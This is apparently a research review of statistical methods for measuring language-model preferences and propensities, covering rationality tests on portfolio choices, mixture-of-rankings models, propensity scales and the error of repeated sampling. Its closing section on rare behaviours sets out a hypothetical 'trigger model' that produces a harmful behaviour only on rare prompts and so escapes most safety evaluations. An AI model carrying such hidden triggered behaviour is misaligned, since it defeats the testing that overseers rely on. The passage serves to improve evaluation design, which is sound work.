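Buchanan and Foster tested whether twelve models choose between investments as if they had a stable preference. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and five were hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with one letter.

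For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the two letters and treated them as the utilities of the two portfolios, so the gap between the logits showed the strength of the preference. Researchers who study people have to infer that strength from many choices. Buchanan and Foster mostly had to infer it that way for the hosted models too, using 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

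They also fitted a formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent:

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here β measures risk aversion, and κ converts differences in value into logits. The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variance in the open-weight models' logit gaps, and β was positive for all twelve models.

The two numbers, β and κ, separate a model's preference from the randomness of its choices. Suppose a risky portfolio has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while a safer one has a return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%. Qwen 3 14B has a β of 0.003 and a κ of 0.63, so it prefers the risky portfolio and, at temperature 1, should choose it about 89% of the time. Ministral 3 8B has a β of 0.011 and prefers the safer one, but its κ is only 0.1, so it should still choose the risky portfolio in about 40% of samples.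 Someone who saw only Ministral's answers might think it had no settled preference.

Buchanan and Foster then ran six tests of rational choice, each with a top score of 1:

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Range of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | All probability falls on the offered letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
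| Continuity | A gradual change from a worse to a better portfolio passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If *a* is likelier than *b*, and *b* than *c*, then *a* is likelier than *c* | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A third, inferior portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

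Transitivity was nearly perfect for most models. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, and the other eleven scored at least 0.957. Haiku's score is based on 25 samples per prompt, so sampling noise may have reversed a few close comparisons. The test uses the weak condition, so choice shares of 100%, 60% and 60% would pass. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before scoring transitivity.

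When the two portfolios were identical, Qwen 3 14B gave one position about 99.95% of the probability, a gap of more than 7 logits. If the same advantage applied to unequal portfolios, it would outweigh a difference of about 12 percentage points in expected return. Buchanan and Foster report that the bias appears only between identical or nearly identical portfolios, so it must shrink quickly once the portfolios differ.

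The scores for irrelevant alternatives are harder to compare. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds between the original two portfolios. A drop in the odds from 15,000:1 to 1,000:1 would also be fifteenfold, but it would hardly affect any choices.

Models with large logit gaps tend to do badly on this test, because the same relative shift in value changes their odds more. Among the seven open-weight models, the order by κ is almost exactly the reverse of the order by test score. Buchanan and Foster found the same pattern when they trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk aversion but a κ of 1, 2 or 4, which scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively. The low scores still show that an option's utility depends partly on the other options, even though the ranking usually stays the same.

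### Choices that do not fit one ranking

Chawla and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task many times, with four wordings and in both orders.

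To test for a single ranking, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average share of wins. They then fitted a curve that predicts choices from the differences between these averages, requiring only that a bigger difference never makes a win less likely. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve to see how much strong stochastic transitivity would appear to fail through sampling noise alone.

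The real choices violated it more than the simulated ones. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The real choices still violated it more when Chawla and colleagues analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so neither mixing prompts nor a constant preference for the first option can explain the difference.

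The excess is how much further the choice shares fell short of the strong condition than the simulated shares did, averaged over all sets of three items. It varied greatly, from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Part of the contrast with Buchanan and Foster comes from the stricter condition, but the tasks also differ. A portfolio in their experiment is two numbers, and a simple formula can put all portfolios on one scale. The people in the moral dilemmas differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, and a model may weight these features differently in different pairs. City populations lie on a single scale, but a model has to know them. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, had an excess of 6 points on the city task.

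Both studies tested Gemma 4 31B and found its choices fairly consistent. It scored 0.968 for transitivity on portfolios, and its excess on the four tasks of Chawla and colleagues was between 1 and 3 points. The two studies' results for this model therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

The violations could also come from the item labels. Chawla and colleagues labelled the two items in each pair with random letters, and their published algorithm draws the letters once per pair and reuses them for every sample. If a model prefers some letters to others, the item with the favoured letter has an advantage in every sample of that pair, whatever the wording or order. This could produce violations even if the model had a single ranking of the items. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for this problem but did not run it. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and saw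 no meaningful difference, although they used other prompts and mostly other models.

### Adding more rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that the choices come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. For every comparison, their model first selects ranking *k* with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, or otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

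*P*(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ))]

Such a mixture can produce the earlier shares of 100%, 60% and 60%. If 60% of samples follow the ranking A, B, C and 40% follow C, A, B, then A always beats B, and A and B each beat C in 60% of samples.

In human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favors protecting doctors, executives and other people of high status. These components have an obvious interpretation because the answers came from many people with different values. Gemma 4 31B's choices needed only one component, which resembled the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68).

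The components of DeepSeek-R1 14B gave very different population ranks to Denver, the 19th largest city in the country. Two put it third among the 50 cities, and the component with the most weight put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas.

Their best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. They hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. A preference for particular letters can't explain these gains, because each hidden pair had its own random letters.

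The gains were small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say the fits on those two tasks had close to one component, but their table shows several components for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. The extra rankings in those fits evidently did little to improve predictions of new choices.

The number of components is also a poor guide to how inconsistent a model is. The last column below counts rankings by weight, so two equally weighted rankings count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.4.

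| Model and task | Excess violation, in percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, city populations | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 2.1 | 4.08 |

Across all models and tasks, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3. In 8 of the 28 fits, the method found a single ranking, although the other test had rejected a single ranking in those cases too. A single component of this model can violate strong stochastic transitivity only through sampling noise, so something other than a mixture must cause the violations in those 8 cases.

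The highest component counts are the least reliable. Chawla and colleagues allowed at most five components, and their method was less accurate on simulated data with five than with one, two or three. Four of the fits also failed convergence checks.

### Other explanations for the same choices

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if one set of scores applies throughout and the disturbances are independent and equally large for every item. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy it, but the family also includes their own mixture, which draws a complete ranking and then follows it. Their test therefore rejects only a narrow kind of random utility model.

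The condition can fail simply because some options' scores are noisier than others. Let A have a score of 0.01 and B a score of 0, both with negligible noise, and let C have a score of −0.25 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A beats B every time, and A and B each beat C in 60% of samples. These are the same shares as before, but here they come from a single set of scores in which only C's is very uncertain. The disagreement about Denver could arise in the same way if the model has one ranking of cities but a very unreliable estimate for one of them.

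Correlated disturbances are another possibility, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these from a mixture. The violations could also arise without any special noise, because each pair is a different prompt and the weights determine a separate probability for each one. Buchanan and Foster's results on irrelevant alternatives show that a model's utilities can shift with the other options in the prompt. If C's utility is higher next to A than next to B, the choices can violate the strong condition even though only the final draw varies between samples.

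Pairwise choices may also fail to show which rankings a mixture contains. Suppose every pair among three items splits 50/50. Half of the answers could follow the ranking A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The split could equally come from B, A, C and C, A, B, or from a coin flip on every question. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model holds two opposed sets of values or none. Asking the model to rank all three items in one reply would help distinguish these cases, although the model might respond differently to that request than to pairwise questions.

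### Whether each answer has its own hidden preference

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which different perspectives compete to produce each answer. They say this describes only the model's behaviour, not its mechanism. Taken literally, it would mean that the model first selects a perspective, or "mode", at random and then answers from it.

Repeated samples of one prompt cannot show whether a model has one stable preference or several. Suppose a model has two equally likely modes and picks A over B with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. Its overall probability of picking A is 0.6. Each sample draws its mode independently, so two samples both pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model with a single probability of 0.6 gives the same result, and taking more samples would not distinguish the two models.

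If the mode lasted for both answers, the chance of picking A twice would be (0.9² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.45. Panel data can reveal different types of people in this way because a person's tastes last from one question to the next. Chawla and colleagues collected every answer from a separate prompt and fitted the mixture only to the number of times each item beat each other item, so an analyst could not detect a mode shared by any two answers.

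A model that answers in one token cannot first draw a mode, because the sampler's first random choice is the answer itself. Qwen 2.5 14B does not write a reasoning trace, and in this experiment it replied with a short structured answer that named a letter. Its fit on half-lives still has an effective number of 4.48 rankings. These rankings compactly describe how the model's probabilities differ from one pair to the next, and can't be modes that it selects anew for each answer.

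Reasoning models are different because they make many random draws before the answer. A trace on a moral dilemma may lead to one choice if it begins with the ages of the two people, and to the other if it begins with who was crossing legally. The early text would then act as a mode for that answer, as in the refusal experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, where the opening of a trace determined whether the model complied.

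Such a mode is visible in the text, so researchers can look for it. Chawla and colleagues suggest analyzing traces as one way to validate their components. Researchers could sort the traces by the principle stated in each, count the choices separately for each principle, and check whether each group of choices fits a single ranking across all pairs. They would have to sort the traces without using the final answer, because otherwise the sorting itself would make each group look consistent. Even then, the stated principle may not be what determined the choice.

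Another approach is to ask two questions in the same conversation and check whether certain answers occur together more often than chance predicts. But state dependence could also produce this pattern, because even a model without modes may continue in line with its first answer, which is now part of the prompt.

Researchers can separate people's lasting tastes from state dependence (the effect of one choice on the next) by assigning the first answer at random. With one-token answers from a language model, random assignment makes no difference, because a given letter produces the same text, and therefore the same probabilities for the next answer, whether the researcher inserted it or the model chose it. Nothing else carries over from the first answer to the second, so any lasting mode must be in the text.

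A hosted service could be an exception. If the provider randomly assigned each conversation to one of two model versions, that would create a real hidden mode lasting the whole conversation.

### A propensity as a position on a scale

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues assume that a model has one position on each propensity scale, such as risk aversion, and test whether that position is useful. They treat the position, θ, as a hidden quantity and estimate it from many tasks. Ability tests do the same, but more ability never hurts, whereas a model can be too cautious or too reckless.

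Each task therefore has an ideal band with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and the chance of success is high when θ lies between them:

*P*(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), *a* sets how steeply success falls at the limits, and *A* scales the curve so it reaches 1 in the middle of the band.

In their example, a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option has the highest average payoff, 15 dollars. The ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1, because a more reckless model would take the third option and a more cautious one the first. With a basic slope of 1, their formula gives a success probability of 1 for a model whose risk aversion is −1, about 0.54 for a model at 1, and about 0.17 for a model at 2.

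They tried this on twelve models and four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity. They ran the models without instructions and with seven system prompts, which asked for levels of the propensity from −3 to +3.

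The estimated positions followed the instructions closely in most cases, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the requested and estimated levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Most of the exceptions concerned introversion, where one model's correlation was only 0.12. The estimates can therefore detect a deliberate change in behaviour. They also show that a position depends on both the model and its system prompt.

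In a harder test, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues examined whether propensities help predict success on tasks not designed to measure them. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first using ratings of each question's demands on 18 abilities, then adding ratings of the propensities the question calls for. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

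On benchmarks that the classifier had not seen in training, the extra ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, and 10 of the 12 models showed an improvement. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the average gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Because the ratings describe the questions and not the models, these modest gains support the idea that questions call for different propensities more directly than they support the idea that each model has one fixed position.

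The experiments did not compare giving each model one position with giving it several. A model that is reckless about money and timid about health might receive an estimate near the middle, which would not describe its behaviour in either area. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that two numbers per propensity might work better than one. Repeated samples would also help separate a model's position from random variation in its answers.

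In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released a battery that extends the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, narcissism and respect for tradition. It contains scoring guides and 8,376 questions written by GPT-4o. The questions for each propensity span ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so researchers could check whether a model's position on the same scale is consistent across them.

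The release does not yet include estimates for any AI system. It reports only a check of whether a second model, GPT-5.1, would assign each question the same range as the one stored when the question was generated. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. A one-level disagreement is as large as the difference each question is supposed to detect, so many of the questions may not measure what they are labeled as measuring.

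Each new question is also meant to catch a departure on only one side of the ideal band, either too much or too little of a propensity, and its stored range extends to one end of the scale. For such questions, the formula with two limits gives nearly the same curve as an ordinary ability test. A researcher can still locate a model between the extremes by combining both kinds of question, as long as the model's position stays the same across questions.

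## What repeated sampling and averaging do to an estimated propensity

An overall rate, such as the share of answers in which a model refuses, is an estimate from a limited number of samples. An evaluator can make the estimate more precise by adding prompts or sampling the same prompts more often, but resampling reduces only part of the uncertainty.

### The standard error with repeated samples

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the target quantity, which is what the evaluator wants to know for a specified set of prompts and settings. Suppose the target is the average response probability over a very large set of prompts. To estimate it, the evaluator picks *n* of the prompts at random, samples *k* responses to each and averages all the outcomes.

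An average of *k* independent samples has 1/*k* of the variance of one sample. If *B* is the between-prompt variance and *W* the within-prompt variance, the observed rate for a randomly picked prompt therefore has variance *B* + *W*/*k*. Averaging over *n* prompts divides this by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*))

A larger *k* reduces only the second term. For example, a behaviour with an overall rate of 0.2, tested on 100 prompts, has a total variance of 0.16. If the intraclass correlation is 0.75, *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.04. If it is 0.25, *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.12.

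| Design and calculation | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sample per prompt | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Ten samples per prompt | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Ten per prompt, wrongly treated as 1,000 independent answers | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Ten per prompt, if only these 100 prompts matter | 0.006 | 0.011 |

At a correlation of 0.75, taking ten times as many samples lowers the standard error from 0.040 to 0.035, and unlimited samples would lower it by less than 0.001 more. At a correlation of 0.25, the gain is larger, but the standard error can't fall below 0.020 without more prompts.

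*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) contains an early statement of this result for language model evaluations. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises evaluators to choose *k* so that *W*/*k* is much smaller than *B*, because further samples then make little difference.

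If the model answers in a single token, the evaluator may be able to read that token's probability directly. This removes the second term, as unlimited sampling would, but it doesn't work for models that write a reasoning trace first.

### Counting the same prompt ten times

The figure of 0.013 in the table would be correct for 1,000 different prompts with one sample each. With 100 prompts, the ten answers to each prompt share its response probability, so they carry less information than ten answers to different prompts. If ρ is the intraclass correlation, the evaluator has to multiply the standard error for independent answers by

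√(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.75, this factor is 2.8, so the 1,000 answers are as informative as about 129 independent ones, and a 95% confidence interval calculated without this factor would contain the correct rate only about 52% of the time. At a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 1.8, the answers are as informative as about 308 independent ones, and the interval would contain the correct rate only about 72% of the time.

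When every prompt has the same number of samples, the evaluator can calculate the standard error of the overall mean by averaging the samples for each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those *n* averages by √*n*. The spread of the averages already reflects both the variance between prompts and the variance among samples of the same prompt, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate them separately.

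Different prompts can also be related. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for grouped data. For every pair of scores in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It rose by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and by a factor of only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

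Miller's threefold increase comes from asking different questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such calculations, wrongly attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question, although repeated sampling can have an effect of similar size, such as the factor of 2.8 above. If a test contains several paraphrases of each request and several samples of each paraphrase, the evaluator should group all the answers to the same request.

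Some evaluators instead run the whole test several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. That standard deviation leaves out the differences between prompts. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, scores from repeated passes through the 100 prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.02, half the standard error of a single pass. The method also measures sampling noise inefficiently. Wang simulated five passes through 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time. The variance estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as an estimate from the answers to individual questions.

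### When only these prompts matter

If the target is the average over a fixed set of 100 prompts, like the benchmark accuracy that Keller and colleagues describe, the first term of the formula drops out. With ten samples per prompt, the standard error is 0.006 in the high-correlation case and 0.011 in the low-correlation case, and more samples can reduce it as far as the evaluator wants. The order of the two cases reverses because a higher correlation now means less randomness in the remaining term.

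Wang considers this target appropriate for a driving theory test whose questions are public, but for few other evaluations, because most tests should show something about questions they do not contain. The target also suits a deployed system with fixed prompts. Reporting 0.006 as the uncertainty about a model's general tendency to refuse would be a serious error.

An evaluator may also test a random subset of a finite benchmark to estimate the score on all of it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for this case, in which the first term is multiplied by 1 − *n*/*N* when the evaluator tests *n* of the benchmark's *N* items. For 100 prompts out of 400, the factor is 0.75, and the standard error at a correlation of 0.75 falls from 0.035 to 0.031. When the evaluator tests all 400, the first term is zero.

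With a fixed set of tasks, one sample per task may give a very accurate estimate, but the evaluator can't tell that it is accurate. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned answers each, where the goal is to estimate the success rate over all 4,400 answers. If the five answers to each task either all succeed or all fail, one answer per task gives the exact rate. But an evaluator who sees only one answer per task can't tell whether the other four would have the same result, so a valid confidence interval has to be wide enough for both possibilities.

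To address this, they spend part of the budget on checking whether repeated answers agree. With 1,100 answers, they sample every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If few pairs disagree, the unseen answers can't differ much from the seen ones, and the interval can be narrower. On records from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the intervals were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The comparison method drew 1,100 of the 4,400 answers at random without regard to task, so part of the reduction comes from covering every task.

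### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

Suppose each new prompt costs *c*₁ to write and check, and each sample costs *c*₂. A prompt with *k* samples then costs *c*₁ + *kc*₂, and dividing the budget by this amount gives the number of prompts the evaluator can afford. For a large set of possible prompts, the variance of the estimate is

(*B* + *W*/*k*)(*c*₁ + *kc*₂) / budget

If we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on *k*. *Bc*₂*k* grows with *k*, because more samples leave less money for new prompts, and *Wc*₁/*k* shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

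*k* = √((*c*₁/*c*₂) × (*W*/*B*))

Survey researchers use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each neighbourhood. The formula gives more samples per prompt when new prompts are expensive and when outcomes vary a lot within prompts. If new prompts cost nothing, it gives zero, so the evaluator should take the minimum of one sample per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a fixed number of responses and free prompts.

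The next table continues the example with a rate of 0.2. A new prompt uses as much of the budget as 12 samples, and the whole budget would cover 1,800 samples.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Standard error, correlation 0.75 | Standard error, correlation 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 138 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 42 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

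The best choices are two samples per prompt at a correlation of 0.75 and six at 0.25. Nearby choices do almost as well, so a rough guess at the correlation is usually enough. One starting point comes from Wang, who found that on many tests of correctness, the spread of accuracy across questions closely follows a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's overall accuracy. That distribution implies an intraclass correlation of 0.5, which makes *W*/*B* equal to 1 and the best *k* the square root of the cost ratio, or about 3.5 in this example. Whether refusals and other propensities follow the same pattern is an open question.

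Messing compared ways of spending a budget on MMLU, where new questions were available at no extra cost. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on a small pilot. The pilot-based allocation added new questions until none were left, then added new wordings of the instructions.

New prompts help less if they are very similar to the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studies GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of math problems generated from templates. Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so going from 5 to 10 problems per template would lower the standard error by only about 2%. The paper recommends estimating the correlation with a pilot of at least 15 templates. This pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the result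 in later evaluations.

An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can still choose how many samples to draw for each one. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics that samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. A prompt with a response probability of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the first should get about 3.6 times as many samples. The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations in advance and has to estimate them with a small pilot.

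A small pilot can make this method less precise than equal allocation, according to a result by Cai and Rafi that *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites. It can also bias the estimate. If a prompt produces the response with probability 0.1, five pilot samples will contain no occurrences 59% of the time. The prompt's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no further samples and its estimated rate stays at zero. If the other prompts with the same probability get 45 more samples each and the evaluator pools these with the pilot samples, the average estimate across both groups will be about 0.047, less than half the correct value. The evaluator can avoid this bias by giving every prompt some new samples after the pilot and calculating the rates from those alone.

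### Partial pooling

So far, each prompt's estimated rate has come only from its own samples. With few samples, the highest and lowest rates will mostly be too extreme, since chance helped to put them there. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average of all prompts:

estimate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × overall average, where *w* = *B*/(*B* + *W*/*k*)

Suppose a prompt shows the behaviour in 6 of 10 samples, while the average rate across all prompts is 0.2. At an intraclass correlation of 0.25, *w* is 0.77 and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.51. At a correlation of 0.75, *w* is 0.97 and the estimate falls only to 0.59, because rates differ more between prompts, which makes an unusual result more credible.

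*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) extends this idea to evaluations with more levels. Its software fits hierarchical Bayesian models, in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and subject areas by model. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values they consider plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the prior with the results to produce a range of plausible values for every level at once.

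Luettgau and colleagues object that methods like Miller's rely on large samples, and they recommend their own when an evaluation has fewer than about 20 results. Agent evaluations can realistically be this small, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Partial pooling also works well when groups differ greatly in size, because the estimates for small groups rely more on data from the other groups.

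HiBayES makes little difference when there is plenty of data. In the *HiBayES* paper's comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used between 257 and 3,498 questions per test, the method confirmed both of the differences that conventional tests had found. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page, however, reports that it found no meaningful differences between two models in cases where conventional tests did.

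In their talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, the statistical software developers Kuhn and Couch (2025) call Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because standard statistical models already treat each question as a source of variation. They fitted a Bayesian and a conventional version of such a model to three answers from each of three language models on 25 programming questions. The choice of version made almost no difference to the estimated gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1, which was 0.55 on the log-odds scale in both.

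Partial pooling requires the analyst to assume that the groups come from a common distribution, which is a poor assumption for a prompt the evaluator has reason to think is special. At a correlation of 0.25, a prompt that shows the behaviour in all 10 samples gets an estimate of only 0.82, so pooling may hide the prompt a safety team is looking for. The shape of the distribution also matters. On GAIA, most tasks had success rates at or near 0 or 1, and Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which allows for such clusters, fitted better than an ordinary binomial model.

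The prior can strongly influence estimates when data are scarce. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. They describe their priors as mildly informative, but the one for differences between subject areas had a scale of only 0.1. Data from thousands of questions outweighed this prior, but with only 20 questions per area, it would have made the two estimates almost equal.

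### Averaging, voting and lower temperature

Averaging more samples makes an estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. If a prompt's response probability is 0.3, the average of its samples is 0.3 in expectation for any *k*. Other common ways to reduce variation produce a different number. The table assumes that the answer is a single token with only two possible values:

| Procedure | Expected rate of the behaviour |
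| --- | --- |
| Average of 5 samples | 0.30 |
| Majority vote of 5 samples | 0.16 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 0.02 |
| Best of 5 samples, where the judge avoids the behaviour if it can | 0.002 |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.16 |
| One sample at temperature 0 | 0 |

A majority vote records the behaviour only if more than half of the samples show it. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.3 in each sample, 16% of votes among five samples record it, but fewer than 1 in 50,000 votes among 101 samples do, even though users would see it in almost a third of their conversations. Votes also exaggerate common behaviours, so a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84 with five samples and approaches 1 with more.

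Voting among answers or picking the best one is legitimate when the product itself works that way. The evaluator should then treat the product's final answer as one sample and repeat the whole procedure to estimate the probability of a given response. That estimate applies to the product, not to the model's individual answers.

Miller advises evaluators not to change the sampling temperature unless they want to study the model at the new temperature. In his example with true-or-false questions, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, probabilities above 0.5 become 1 and those below become 0. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. With one sample per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so the evaluator gains nothing by lowering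 it. With many samples per question, temperature 1 gives a more precise average.

The average score stays at 0.5 in that example only because the probabilities are symmetrical. If they are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. Wang saw a similar shift in the variance on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variance came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from randomness in the answers to each question at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

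A fixed seed, as Wang notes, does keep the same expected score, although it makes the estimate no more precise.

Averaging can also change the target if some prompts have more samples than others. Suppose an evaluator takes 90 extra samples from a prompt that looked worrying. An average over all the answers would give that prompt far more weight than the rest, so the evaluator should average within each prompt first and then across prompts. The same choice arises with subject areas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its average over all answers was about 78%, while the midpoint of its two scores was about 66%. The 78% is its expected score on a question drawn at random from the combined set, and the 66% gives both areas equal weight. Luettgau and colleagues call the higher figure an overestimate, but that is true only if the target weights the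 two areas equally.

### When the average describes no prompt

As with cases A and B, very different models can have the same average, and an average of 0.5 may be far from the response probability for every prompt. The table compares three models with the same average, each tested on 100 prompts with ten samples per prompt.

| Response probabilities | Prompts with 0 or 10 occurrences | Standard error for similar prompts |
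| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for half of the prompts, 1 for the other half | 100% | 0.050 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 18% | 0.032 |
| 0.5 for every prompt | 0.2% | 0.016 |

The GAIA results, from about ten runs per task, came closest to the first row. The average success rate on such a benchmark mainly reflects its mix of easy and hard tasks.

An evaluator should therefore publish the distribution of observed rates across prompts as well as the average. Readers also need the number of samples per prompt, because chance widens the distribution when that number is small.

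Researchers should state which set of prompts a standard error applies to, since with the same data it can be 0.006 for one set of prompts and 0.035 for the wider set they came from. If they also report the between-prompt and within-prompt variances, readers can work out how precise a different design would be. Wang recommends that leaderboards release their results for individual questions, ideally with several answers to each, so that other researchers can estimate both variances.

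## Rare behaviours and repeated attempts

A behaviour that occurs in one answer in a thousand hardly affects a model's average score, but a service that answers billions of prompts will produce it constantly. The chance that a tester or user sees it depends on how the probability of the behaviour varies between prompts.

Suppose two models show a harmful behaviour at an average rate of 0.1%. The uniform model has a 0.1% chance of showing it in each response, whatever the prompt. The trigger model always shows it on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. The table gives the chance of at least one occurrence.

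| Prompts and samples | Uniform model | Trigger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |
| One random prompt, 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 random prompts, 1,000 times each | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

If every prompt is new, each answer from either model has a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a user retries the same prompt, each retry has another 0.1% chance with the uniform model, but with the trigger model the behaviour will never appear unless that prompt is a trigger.

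The last row could describe a real safety evaluation. The uniform model would produce the behaviour about 100 times in 100,000 answers. The trigger model would produce it only if at least one of the 100 prompts was a trigger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Even sampling each prompt a million times would not raise that probability.

### More prompts or more samples

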